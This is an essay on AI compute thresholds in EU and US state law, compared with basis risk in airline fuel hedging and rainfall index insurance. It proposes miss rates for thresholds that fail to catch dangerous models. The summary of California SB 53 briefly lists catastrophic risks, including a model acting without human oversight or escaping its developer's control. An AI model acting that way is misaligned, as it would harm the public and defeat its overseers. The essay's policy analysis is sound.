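# Basis risk when AI rules regulate compute instead of capability

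## What do AI compute thresholds measure, and what are they meant to catch?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which legal duties begin for the developer of an AI model. A company that uses more than that amount to train a model has to do things such as test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents, while companies that use less are mostly exempt. The European Union and California apply such thresholds today, and New York and Illinois will join them on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers care about what the models can do and the damage that might follow, but both are hard to measure, so the rules rely on computation, which is easy to count. Drought insurance that pays out when a rain gauge stays below a set level has a similar problem, because it will sometimes pay a farmer who lost nothing or fail to pay one who was ruined. Insurers call the risk of such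 a mismatch basis risk. For AI models, the size of the mismatch depends partly on what computation is counted and what the count is a proxy for.

### Counting the operations

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes a large body of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defense of such thresholds from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has traveled.

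For large language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how each parameter should then change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

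Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula ignores some smaller terms, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the active ones. The estimate is still good enough to place Llama 3.1 405B well above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and well below California's threshold of 10^26.

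One can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 such chips running at full rated speed for a year, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. Because this method uses the data center's logs and bills rather than the model's design and dataset size, it is useful for checking a developer's figure.

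There is no standard method for either count. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute behind the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% counting error equals a little over two months of growth. This seems right for a regulator watching the whole field, but for a developer close to the threshold, the details determine whether the law applies. The most important detail is which stages of training to include.

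Published compute estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They omit earlier test runs and post-training, the later refinement of the model. Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for doing tasks well. The laws count more than this. A recital of the EU's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data to pre-training. The three American states include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer. They also count both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot fall below the threshold by switching number formats.

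Heim and Koessler prefer to exclude post-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model too often for a running total to be practical. Fine-tuning, they add, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the states' decision to include post-training now looks like the better choice. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 14% of that for post-training, the total is about 1.03 × 10^26, and the model crosses California's threshold only because the statute counts both stages.

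None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer users after release. For a popular model, this can eventually be many times the training compute.

### Compute, capability and harm

Lawmakers are interested in compute because using more of it has tended to produce more capable models. The evidence for this is known as scaling laws. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. When developers increase the parameters, data and compute together, the loss falls so smoothly that they can forecast it from smaller runs. Models that predict text better have usually also been better at useful tasks such as writing code or answering exam questions.

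This last link is looser than the one between compute and loss. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady progress until an answer is entirely right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sensibly replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter. A nearly correct recipe for a nerve agent is much less dangerous than one that works. So the danger may jump even if a model's underlying skill grows smoothly.

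Compute is what a developer puts into a model, capability is what the model can do when someone uses it well, and harm is the resulting damage to people and property. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so two models with equal compute can differ a good deal in capability. The harm from equally capable models can also differ, depending on who gets hold of them and how well prepared the targets are.

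All three appear in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The harm comes under the heading of "catastrophic risk." By the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of these kinds:

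- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The act later requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk." But neither the harm nor the capability determines whom the act covers. It applies only to "frontier models," which are broadly trained, general-purpose models that used more than 10^26 operations of training compute.

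The EU's AI Act has a similar structure but a different target. Its test for "systemic risk" in general-purpose models is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. That target moves whenever someone releases a better model, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold used as a proxy for it stays fixed until someone changes the law.

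### The lines and what they trigger

The EU uses two compute thresholds. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, within two weeks according to Rijo. Commission guidelines from July 2025 add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose and its provider has lighter duties. These rules have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended the act in May 2026, but Rijo still gives the higher threshold as 10^25 FLOP in October.

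President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Governor Newsom signed a later bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

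New York and Illinois then copied most of California's law, though neither state's version is in force yet. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced changes agreed with the legislature. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold and nearly identical definitions. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register with the state, and registration was already open in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

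Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that it is the first state AI law to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and it gives large developers an extra year before the heaviest duties begin.

| Rule | Line | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
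|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluations, assessing and reducing risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
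| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53, large developers | 10^26 and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also a public safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, with the same revenue tier | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register with the state and share the cost of oversight | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
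| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26, with the same revenue tier | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government, reports on the security of the model, results of adversarial testing | No longer in force |

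Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the state laws already work as something close to a national standard because developers sell the same models everywhere. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's main one, which a proposed federal law would share. Training compute growing fourfold a year would cover that gap in about 20 months. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Far fewer were above 10^26, according to Rijo.

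The duties that apply above the threshold also differ. In Europe, a company must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. In California, a company with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about the model on a web page, be honest about the model's risks and report serious incidents. An error in the threshold therefore matters more in Europe, where a harmless model above it creates more work and a dangerous model below it escapes more scrutiny.

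### Why lawmakers chose compute

California's statute includes some of the legislature's reasoning about how to define a frontier model. Every year from January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards and hear from academics, companies and the open-source community. Most of these criteria concern how convenient the measure is to use. They address how closely it tracks danger only indirectly, through the instruction that the definition should apply to models at the frontier.

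Compute does well on these criteria. Because a developer must reserve and pay for chips, it plans the training run in advance and knows roughly how much compute it will use. SB 53 makes use of this by covering anyone who has begun training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The obvious alternatives are available only later, since nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Compute use is also easy to verify, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without revealing anything about the model.

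Compute is also hard to game if the model design and training method stay the same, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker, and presumably less dangerous, model. But training methods improve, and a developer with a better method can get the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this, but they consider it gradual technical progress rather than deliberate circumvention. That may be a fair point about developers' motives, but it makes little difference to the regulator, because a capable model falls below the threshold either way.

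A high threshold also spares universities and small companies without exempting them by name, because training compute is expensive. According to the SB 53 findings, one of the law's aims is to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

None of these arguments depends on compute being a good measure of risk, and its defenders do not present it as one. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm." They accept that risk estimates and capability tests would track danger better, but argue for compute as a cheap, early filter to pick out models worth a closer look. They propose that crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the company to spend money on understanding its risks. The results of that work, more than the compute figure, should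 determine which safeguards the company needs. If a rule imposes safeguards at the threshold as a precaution, the company should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

By this standard the existing rules do fairly well. The executive order mostly collected information. The EU's duties are heavier, but what a provider has to mitigate depends on what its own risk assessment finds. Heim and Koessler judged both the order and the EU rules to be largely consistent with their proposal. SB 53 leaves the second stage to the large developers, who choose and publish their own capability thresholds.

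Evaluating the models that cross a threshold corrects only one of the two errors the threshold can make. If the rule covers a harmless model, which is a false alarm, the developer can find out through some testing and paperwork that there is little to worry about. But the rule does not send a dangerous model to evaluation if it misses the model in the first place. SB 53 requires no assessment of a model below 10^26, though it encourages developers to report serious incidents involving one. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold by its own decision, but it has to notice the model first. California's legislators acknowledged the gap in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that additional legislation may be needed then.

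## What is basis risk, and how do hedgers and insurers measure it?

Insurers borrowed the term "basis risk" from the futures markets, where the basis is the difference between the price of what a company wants to protect and the price of the contract it uses as protection. Basis risk is the risk that this difference will change, making the hedge imperfect. Airlines routinely face this risk when they hedge jet fuel, because they mostly use contracts on other commodities.

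### Hedging jet fuel with crude oil

Fuel makes up about a third of the operating costs of large American passenger airlines (Lim and Turner, 2016). Competition often keeps an airline from raising fares when fuel gets more expensive, so it may buy crude oil futures, which are contracts that set a price now for oil to be delivered later. The airline sells the contracts before the delivery date, and if the price of oil has risen, the profit helps pay for jet fuel.

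Contracts on jet fuel itself would be a better match, and some airlines, such as Delta and JetBlue, use them for part of their hedging. But these contracts are more expensive because the jet fuel market is smaller, as McGraw Hill's textbook note *Jet Fuel and Basis Risk* explains. Crude is cheaper to trade, and because refiners make jet fuel from it, the two prices move together in the long run. In the short run, they can diverge. Traders call the gap between the price of crude and the price of the products refined from it the crack spread, and it varies a lot. Suppose trouble at refineries pushes jet fuel up by 10 cents a gallon while crude falls by 10 cents. The airline then pays 10 cents more for each gallon of fuel and also loses 10 cents on its futures, which leaves it worse off than if it had not hedged.

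Basis risk is different from regretting a hedge because prices fell. Airlines have been cutting back on new fuel hedges since the Iran war made fuel expensive, because they fear being locked into high prices, according to The Straits Times' *As Iran war drags on, airlines pull back on fuel hedges* (2026). A perfect hedge would have the same drawback, since fixing a price means giving up the chance of a lower one. Today's basis problem is the crack spread, which is keeping airlines' costs higher for longer, according to *An era of relatively benign fuel assumptions has given way*, a report from the aviation research firm CAPA. Crude futures don't protect against that part of the price.

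How much crude should an airline buy, then? Let ΔS be the change in the price of a gallon of jet fuel over the life of the hedge, and ΔF the change in the price of the futures, also per gallon. If the airline buys futures on h gallons of crude for each gallon of jet fuel it will need, its net cost per gallon changes by

ΔS − hΔF

Write σ_S and σ_F for the standard deviations of the two price changes, which measure how large the swings typically are. Write ρ for their correlation, which is 1 if they always move in proportion and 0 if they show no tendency to move together. The variance of the net cost, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

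σ_S² − 2hρσ_Sσ_F + h²σ_F²

and this is the same as

(hσ_F − ρσ_S)² + σ_S²(1 − ρ²)

Only the first term depends on h. It is a square, so it cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when

h = ρσ_S/σ_F

This is the minimum-variance hedge ratio. The other term, σ_S²(1 − ρ²), is the variance that no quantity of crude futures can remove. Buying more than h gallons increases the variance, because it exposes the airline to swings in the crude price that are unrelated to its fuel bill.

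In 1979 the economist Louis Ederington proposed judging a hedge by the share of the variance it removes. For the best hedge, that share is ρ². Lien, Lee and colleagues (2012) call this the most popular criterion for judging a hedge. An analyst can calculate it easily by regressing past changes in the jet fuel price on past changes in the futures price. The slope of the fitted line is h, and the R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is the hedge's effectiveness.

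Suppose jet fuel has a standard deviation of 30 cents a gallon, crude has one of 25 cents, and the correlation is 0.9. Then h is 0.9 × 30/25, or 1.08. To cover a million gallons of jet fuel, the airline buys about 26 contracts of 42,000 gallons each. The hedge removes 81% of the variance, but the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the price, falls only to 13 cents a gallon, or 44% of what it was.

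| Correlation | Variance that remains | Standard deviation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |

Real fuel hedges fall in the middle of this table. Lim and Turner cite a 2005 analysis that found that, over two years, jet fuel had a correlation of about 0.9 with heating oil and about 0.8 with crude. They also report a rule of thumb from American accounting that a hedge is "highly effective" if the correlation is at least 0.9 or the R² is at least 0.8. So a hedge can meet that standard and still leave the airline with almost half of its typical swing in costs.

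All of this assumes that the correlation is stable. According to the same 2005 analysis, heating oil and jet fuel prices at times did not track each other at all. Lim and Turner used prices from 1994 to 2014 and models in which the best hedge ratio changes over time, and found that heating oil was the best substitute for jet fuel however long the airline held the contract. But a correlation is an average over the whole sample, and it can be much lower in the months when the airline most needs the hedge. Southwest Airlines, which made $1.3 billion on its fuel contracts in 2008 and lost money on them in 2011 and 2012, has warned investors that "ineffectiveness is inherent in hedging jet fuel" with contracts on related commodities.

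### India's rainfall insurance

Conventional crop insurance pays for the loss itself, so someone has to check what happened in the field. For a farmer with a hectare of maize, the check can cost more than the premium. Index insurance avoids this check by paying when an index, such as rainfall at a nearby gauge, crosses a trigger. This is cheap, and because farmers cannot influence the gauge, they gain nothing by neglecting their crops. But the policy can fail to pay for a lost crop, because rain may fall on the gauge and not on the field, or the crop may fail for reasons other than drought.

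Insurers call a loss without a payment downside basis risk, and a payment without a loss upside basis risk. *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* (Stoeffler, Barré and Carter, 2015) calls these false negatives and false positives, and rightly counts both as defects. An unneeded payment benefits the farmer who gets it, but it makes the policy more expensive for every buyer.

For a long time hardly anyone measured how often these errors happened. Insurers set their premiums from the history of the index and didn't need data on individual farms. One of the few schemes with usable data is India's Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme, a subsidized program that covered 9 million farmers. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016), a World Bank working paper, compared the scheme's payments with crop yields for 270 products in one state.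 The data ran from 1999 to 2007 and gave 2,430 cases, one for each product in each year.

They called a year bad if the area's yield was no more than 30% of its average, and good otherwise. They called a payment significant if it exceeded the commercial premium, which is the price of the policy.

| | Good year | Bad year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, or an insignificant one | 1,481 | 75 | 1,556 |
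| Significant payment | 801 | 73 | 874 |
| Total | 2,282 | 148 | 2,430 |

In 75 of the 148 bad years, the policy paid nothing or too little to matter. The chance of going without meaningful protection in a bad year was therefore 51%, which Morsink and colleagues call the probability of catastrophic basis risk.

Of the 874 significant payments, 801 came in good years. But "good" includes any harvest above 30% of average, even if an area lost half its crop, so some of those 801 payments probably went to people who needed them. Even so, the index was only weakly informative. Significant payments came in 49% of the bad years and 35% of the good ones. Bad years made up 6% of all cases and only 8% of those with a significant payment.

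When disasters are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures what happens in good years. The scheme's payments matched the harvest in 1,554 cases, or 64%, but a policy that never paid anyone would have matched it in all 2,282 good years and scored 94%. The 51% figure avoids this problem because it uses only the bad years.

Morsink and colleagues also calculated the probability of catastrophic basis risk in a second way and got 33%. They fitted a smooth curve showing the chance of a payment at each level of yield, instead of sorting the years into two groups. At a yield of 30% of average, the chance of a payment was 67%, so the chance of no payment was 33%. This is lower than the first estimate mainly because the curve counts any payment, however small. A farmer who paid 100 rupees for a policy, lost the crop and got 20 back counts as protected under the second method but not under the first.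 The curve also gives the chance at a yield of exactly 30% of average, while the table pools all the years at or below that level.

They consider the curve more rigorous because it uses the full range of yields and makes the cutoff easy to move. But the 51% seems closer to the truth for a farmer who wants to know whether the policy would have helped, because a payment smaller than the premium leaves the farmer worse off than with no policy.

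Neither percentage takes full account of the size of the payments. For this, the same paper proposes the catastrophic performance ratio:

catastrophic performance ratio = average payment in catastrophic years ÷ commercial premium

The average includes the catastrophic years in which the policy paid nothing, so it equals the chance of a payment in such a year multiplied by the average size of the payments made. A ratio of 6 means a farmer who loses nearly everything gets back six times the premium on average, which Morsink and colleagues would consider reliable cover. They describe a ratio of 1.1 as low value for anyone who mainly worries about the worst case.

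The Indian scheme had a ratio of 1.01, meaning that a farmer who paid 100 rupees and then suffered a catastrophic loss got back 101 on average. The fitted line was almost flat, so the average payment hardly depended on the harvest. The true ratio is probably lower, because the yields were averages for whole subdistricts and the index is even less likely to reflect losses that hit one farm but not its neighbors.

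The insurance industry's usual measure, the incurred claims ratio, would not have revealed any of this. It divides all payments by all premiums, so it doesn't show whether the money reaches farmers in bad years, which is what matters to them. A product could return 80% of its premiums, which looks like decent value, and still pay out as randomly as a lottery.

### Why insurers should not rely on correlation

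A hedger would want to summarize the Indian scheme with a correlation. Morsink and colleagues reject this because a correlation treats missed payouts and unneeded payouts as equally bad. That is reasonable for an airline that wants a predictable budget, since an error of 10 cents is about the same nuisance in either direction. But for a poor farmer, an unneeded payout is just some extra cash, while a missed one comes after losing both the crop and the premium, and may force the farmer to sell an ox or take a child out of school.

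Two policies can have the same correlation between loss and payment but give very different protection. Suppose ten of 100 seasons are catastrophic. The first policy pays in five of the ten catastrophes and never in a normal season. The second pays in all ten catastrophes and also in nine normal seasons. The correlation is 0.69 for both, even though the first policy misses half the catastrophes. The second would cost nearly four times as much for the same size of payment, since it pays 19 times instead of five. Whether the extra protection is worth the money depends on how bad a catastrophe is, which the correlation does not measure.

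Stoeffler and colleagues suggest comparing a policy at every level of loss with perfect insurance, which would always pay when the yield is below the trigger and never when it is above. On a graph of the chance of payment at each yield, the area between the lines for the real policy and perfect insurance measures how far the real policy falls short. In its simplest form, this measure treats all errors alike, as a correlation does, so the researchers add two refinements. One gives more weight to yields that occur more often. The other raises the size of each error to a power greater than one, so that a single large failure counts for more than several small ones. These refinements conflict because the worst harvests are also the rarest. The choice of weights therefore depends on what one thinks the insurance is for, and two sensible people could rank the same two policies differently.

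All these measures need a lot of data on rare events. If a policy pays once a decade, testing a single product would take many decades, and by then the crops and the climate would have changed. Morsink and colleagues therefore pool the data from all 270 products. Even so, the 51% is based on just 148 bad years, many of which must have come from the same drought in neighboring areas.

### Bad gauges and other bad luck

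Some of the 75 missed payments in India may not have been the fault of the index, because a rainfall policy does not cover losses from other causes, such as locusts. Morsink and colleagues therefore divide basis risk by which losses they count. "Insured peril basis risk" compares payments with losses from the cause named in the policy, while "production smoothing basis risk" compares them with all losses of production, whatever the cause.

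They give the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana. Angela pays 100 cedis for 1,000 cedis of cover against low rainfall, measured by a gauge 2 kilometers from the field, and takes out a loan for better seed and fertilizer. Locusts damage the maize early in the season, and floods destroy the rest before the harvest. The gauge never records a drought, so the policy pays nothing. The policy works as advertised, because it covers only low rainfall. But Angela has no crop, no payment and a loan to repay, which is the worst possible result on the production measure.

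An insurer with a contract to honor will look at the first measure, but a government or charity that wants to reduce poverty should look at the second. Morsink and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to sell drought cover where floods cause most of the losses just because drought cover is easier to design. The Indian data do not include the causes of crop failure, so the 51%, the 33% and the 1.01 all concern production and do not show how much of the problem better rain gauges would fix.

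A study from Kenya comes closer to separating the two. In January 2010 an insurance pilot for herding families began in Marsabit, a dry northern region. Its index uses satellite images of pasture greenness to predict the share of an area's livestock that will die that season. When the prediction exceeds 15%, the policy pays the excess. Researchers had fitted the index to past livestock deaths to minimize basis risk. In *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014) checked its performance using four years of surveys from 736 households. They think it is close to a best case for this kind of insurance.

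Their method divides the error for each household into two parts:

household's loss − index = (household's loss − average loss in the area) + (average loss in the area − index)

The first part is idiosyncratic, meaning it comes from differences between neighbors, and no index for the whole area can capture it. The second part is design error, which a better index could reduce.

Design error was common even in this carefully built product. The surveys covered four areas over eight seasons, giving 32 cases. In eight cases the index required a payment although average losses were below 15%, and in four it required none although losses were above 15%. *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016), the published version of the study, found that despite these errors the insurance cut households' exposure to large shared losses by 63% on average. But policyholders still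 had 69% of their original risk from heavy losses.

The two figures are consistent because most of the risk was not shared among neighbors. Drought was the largest cause of livestock deaths, but some families lost many animals in seasons when their neighbors lost few. Neither location nor anything the researchers knew about the households explained much of this variation. In five of the 16 localities surveyed, the shared part was less than 15% of the total risk, so even a perfect local index would have helped little there. In four others, it was more than 40%.

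The 2014 version also shows that the choice of risk measure can change the conclusion. At the unsubsidized premium, full cover raised the variance of households' outcomes by 4.7% on average, so by Ederington's criterion the insurance was worse than none. But variance counts an unexpected payment to a family with healthy animals as risk, just as it counts the loss of a herd. Jensen and colleagues also measured skewness, which here reflects how far outcomes stretch toward severe losses, and it improved by 45%. They estimated how much families with different degrees of caution would value the insurance, and found that most would be better off with it. These results exclude households that had no animals left at some point in the surveys, so the worst shocks are probably underrepresented.

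### Why a very cautious farmer may refuse

Index insurance has sold badly. In trials in two Indian states, only 5% to 10% of households bought rainfall cover, although they overwhelmingly named rainfall as their most important risk. Surprisingly, the most cautious people seemed to buy the least. Clarke (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, argues that low demand can be a rational response to basis risk and high prices. Other economists had blamed a lack of cash, poor understanding of the product or distrust of the insurer.

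The argument uses a model with four possible outcomes, since the farmer may or may not have a loss and the policy may or may not pay. Suppose a farmer earns 180 in a normal year and 60 when the crop fails, which happens one year in three. A policy costs 20 and pays 60 when the index triggers, which also happens one year in three, so its price equals its average payment. When the crop fails, the index triggers two times out of three.

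| Outcome | Probability | Income without the policy | Income with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good crop, no payment | 5/9 | 180 | 160 |
| Good crop, payment | 1/9 | 180 | 220 |
| Failed crop, payment | 2/9 | 60 | 100 |
| Failed crop, no payment | 1/9 | 60 | 40 |

Average income is 140 with or without the policy. The correlation between loss and payment is 0.5, and the policy covers half of the possible loss, which is the minimum-variance hedge. It removes 25% of the variance in income, as Ederington's formula predicts. But the worst possible income falls from 60 to 40, because the farmer can now lose both the crop and the premium. A family that needs 50 to get through the year would have enough in the worst case without the policy, but would fall 10 short with it.

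Ordinary insurance pays whenever there is a loss, as long as the insurer honors its contracts. It therefore always improves the worst outcome, and a more cautious person should want more of it. Index insurance may not pay after a loss, leaving the buyer worse off by the premium, so someone who cares only about the worst outcome should buy none at any price above zero. Someone who does not mind risk will not buy it either if it costs more than it pays on average, so only people in between might want it. In the working paper *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, Clarke (2011) shows that for standard models of caution, demand first rises and then falls as people become more cautious.

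The outcome in the last row of the table, where the crop fails but the index does not trigger, is the main reason cautious farmers would not want full cover. If the policy refunded the premium in that case, the worst income would be 60 again, and even the most cautious farmer would want full cover. But someone would have to check the loss, which is the expense index insurance was meant to avoid. Insurers can reduce the problem with occasional audits and with indexes that combine readings at more than one geographic scale.

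The argument about extreme caution has little relevance to ordinary farmers, who care about more than the very worst case. Clarke's second result applies to anyone who dislikes risk. In the four-outcome model, they should not buy a policy if its average payment after a loss is no more than the premium. On average, such a policy takes money from the buyer in bad years as well as good ones, and only adds uncertainty. The catastrophic performance ratio is based on the same comparison, which is why 1 is its natural dividing line. The Indian scheme's ratio was 1.01 or less, right around that line.

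Clarke applied this test to weather insurance products for maize in a developing country that the paper does not name, using 261 pairs of yields and payments from 31 subdistricts. On average, the products would have paid 29.7% of their maximum. In the areas and years with the lowest yields, they would have paid 52.0%, or 1.75 times as much. So if the premium is more than 1.75 times the average payment, no risk-averse farmer should buy. For seven unsubsidized rainfall policies in India, other researchers had found premiums between 1.75 and 5.26 times the average payment. If those policies tracked losses about as well as the maize products did, the farmers who turned them down were right to do so. Even if the premium equaled the average payment, the farmers in Clarke's main calculation would have insured less than 10% of their possible loss.

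This does not prove that people refused because of basis risk. Clarke accepts that cash shortages and distrust also affect demand, and farmers may well have turned down a bad product for reasons unrelated to its quality. Sales are also a poor guide to quality. Harrison, Ng and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, found that the factors that make people more likely to buy index insurance differ from those that make it good for them.

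## How can the same measures be applied to a compute threshold?

A compute threshold has the same parts as a rainfall policy. Training compute is the index, and 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is the trigger. When a model's training compute passes the trigger, its developer takes on legal duties, which correspond to the insurance payment. A dangerous capability, or the harm that follows from it, corresponds to the lost crop.

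| | Rainfall insurance | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Rainfall at a gauge | Training compute |
| Trigger | A set level of rain | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP |
| Result of crossing it | A payment | Duties such as testing and reporting |
| What the index stands for | A lost crop | A dangerous capability, or the harm from it |
| Miss | The crop fails and the policy pays nothing | A dangerous model escapes the duties |
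| False alarm | The harvest is good and the policy pays | A harmless model comes under the duties |
| Cost of the protection | The farmer's premium | Compliance work for developers, staff time for the regulator |

A farmer pays the premium and also suffers when the policy fails to pay out, so one person can weigh the two. With a compute threshold, developers bear most of the burden of false alarms, while the public bears most of the harm from misses. They will probably disagree about how many of each to accept.

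No published study seems to have calculated the insurers' measures for an AI law, so the mapping is an analogy that still needs testing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about a leading machine-learning conference, finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds: some favor well-designed ones, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside closer proxies. A miss rate would not settle this disagreement, but it would give researchers a specific number to debate.

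### Counting the errors

Someone first has to decide which models are dangerous, much as Morsink and colleagues had to decide how small a harvest made a bad year. Once a regulator has settled on a level of capability, two fractions describe how well the threshold does:

miss rate = dangerous models below the threshold ÷ all dangerous models

false alarm share = harmless models above the threshold ÷ all models above the threshold

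The miss rate is calculated the same way as the 51% for India's rainfall insurance. The false alarm share for that scheme was 92%, under a generous definition of a good year.

The false alarm share, meaning the share of covered models that are harmless, is easy to confuse with the share of harmless models that the rule covers. If a rule covers all of 20 dangerous models and only 1% of 10,000 harmless ones, it covers 120 models, and 100 of them, or 83%, are false alarms. A regulator also needs to know the miss rate, because a rule can have a low false alarm share by covering very few models.

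Both fractions assume a sharp line between dangerous and harmless models, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously. Two models that nobody could tell apart in use may be counted differently because one falls just short of the chosen level and the other just past it. The regulator can at least move the level a little and check how much the fractions change.

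### From compute to capability, and from capability to harm

Morsink and colleagues separate losses from the cause named in a policy from losses of any kind. A compute threshold needs a similar division, between the step from compute to capability and the step from capability to harm. For any one model:

harm − average harm at that compute = (harm − average harm at that capability) + (average harm at that capability − average harm at that compute)

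Like the equation for Kenyan herds, this one always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. The last bracket is the error in the step from compute to capability. This error is large when a developer with unusually good methods gets a highly capable model from a modest training run. Capability tests could reduce it. The other bracket contains everything that capability does not determine, such as who uses the model, and no test of the model alone can remove it.

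Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks a model's prediction error, prediction error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. Each link adds error. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.9, high enough for accountants to call a fuel hedge highly effective. If the relationships are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it plus unrelated noise, the correlations multiply. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.73, and compute would account for only 53% of the variation in risk.

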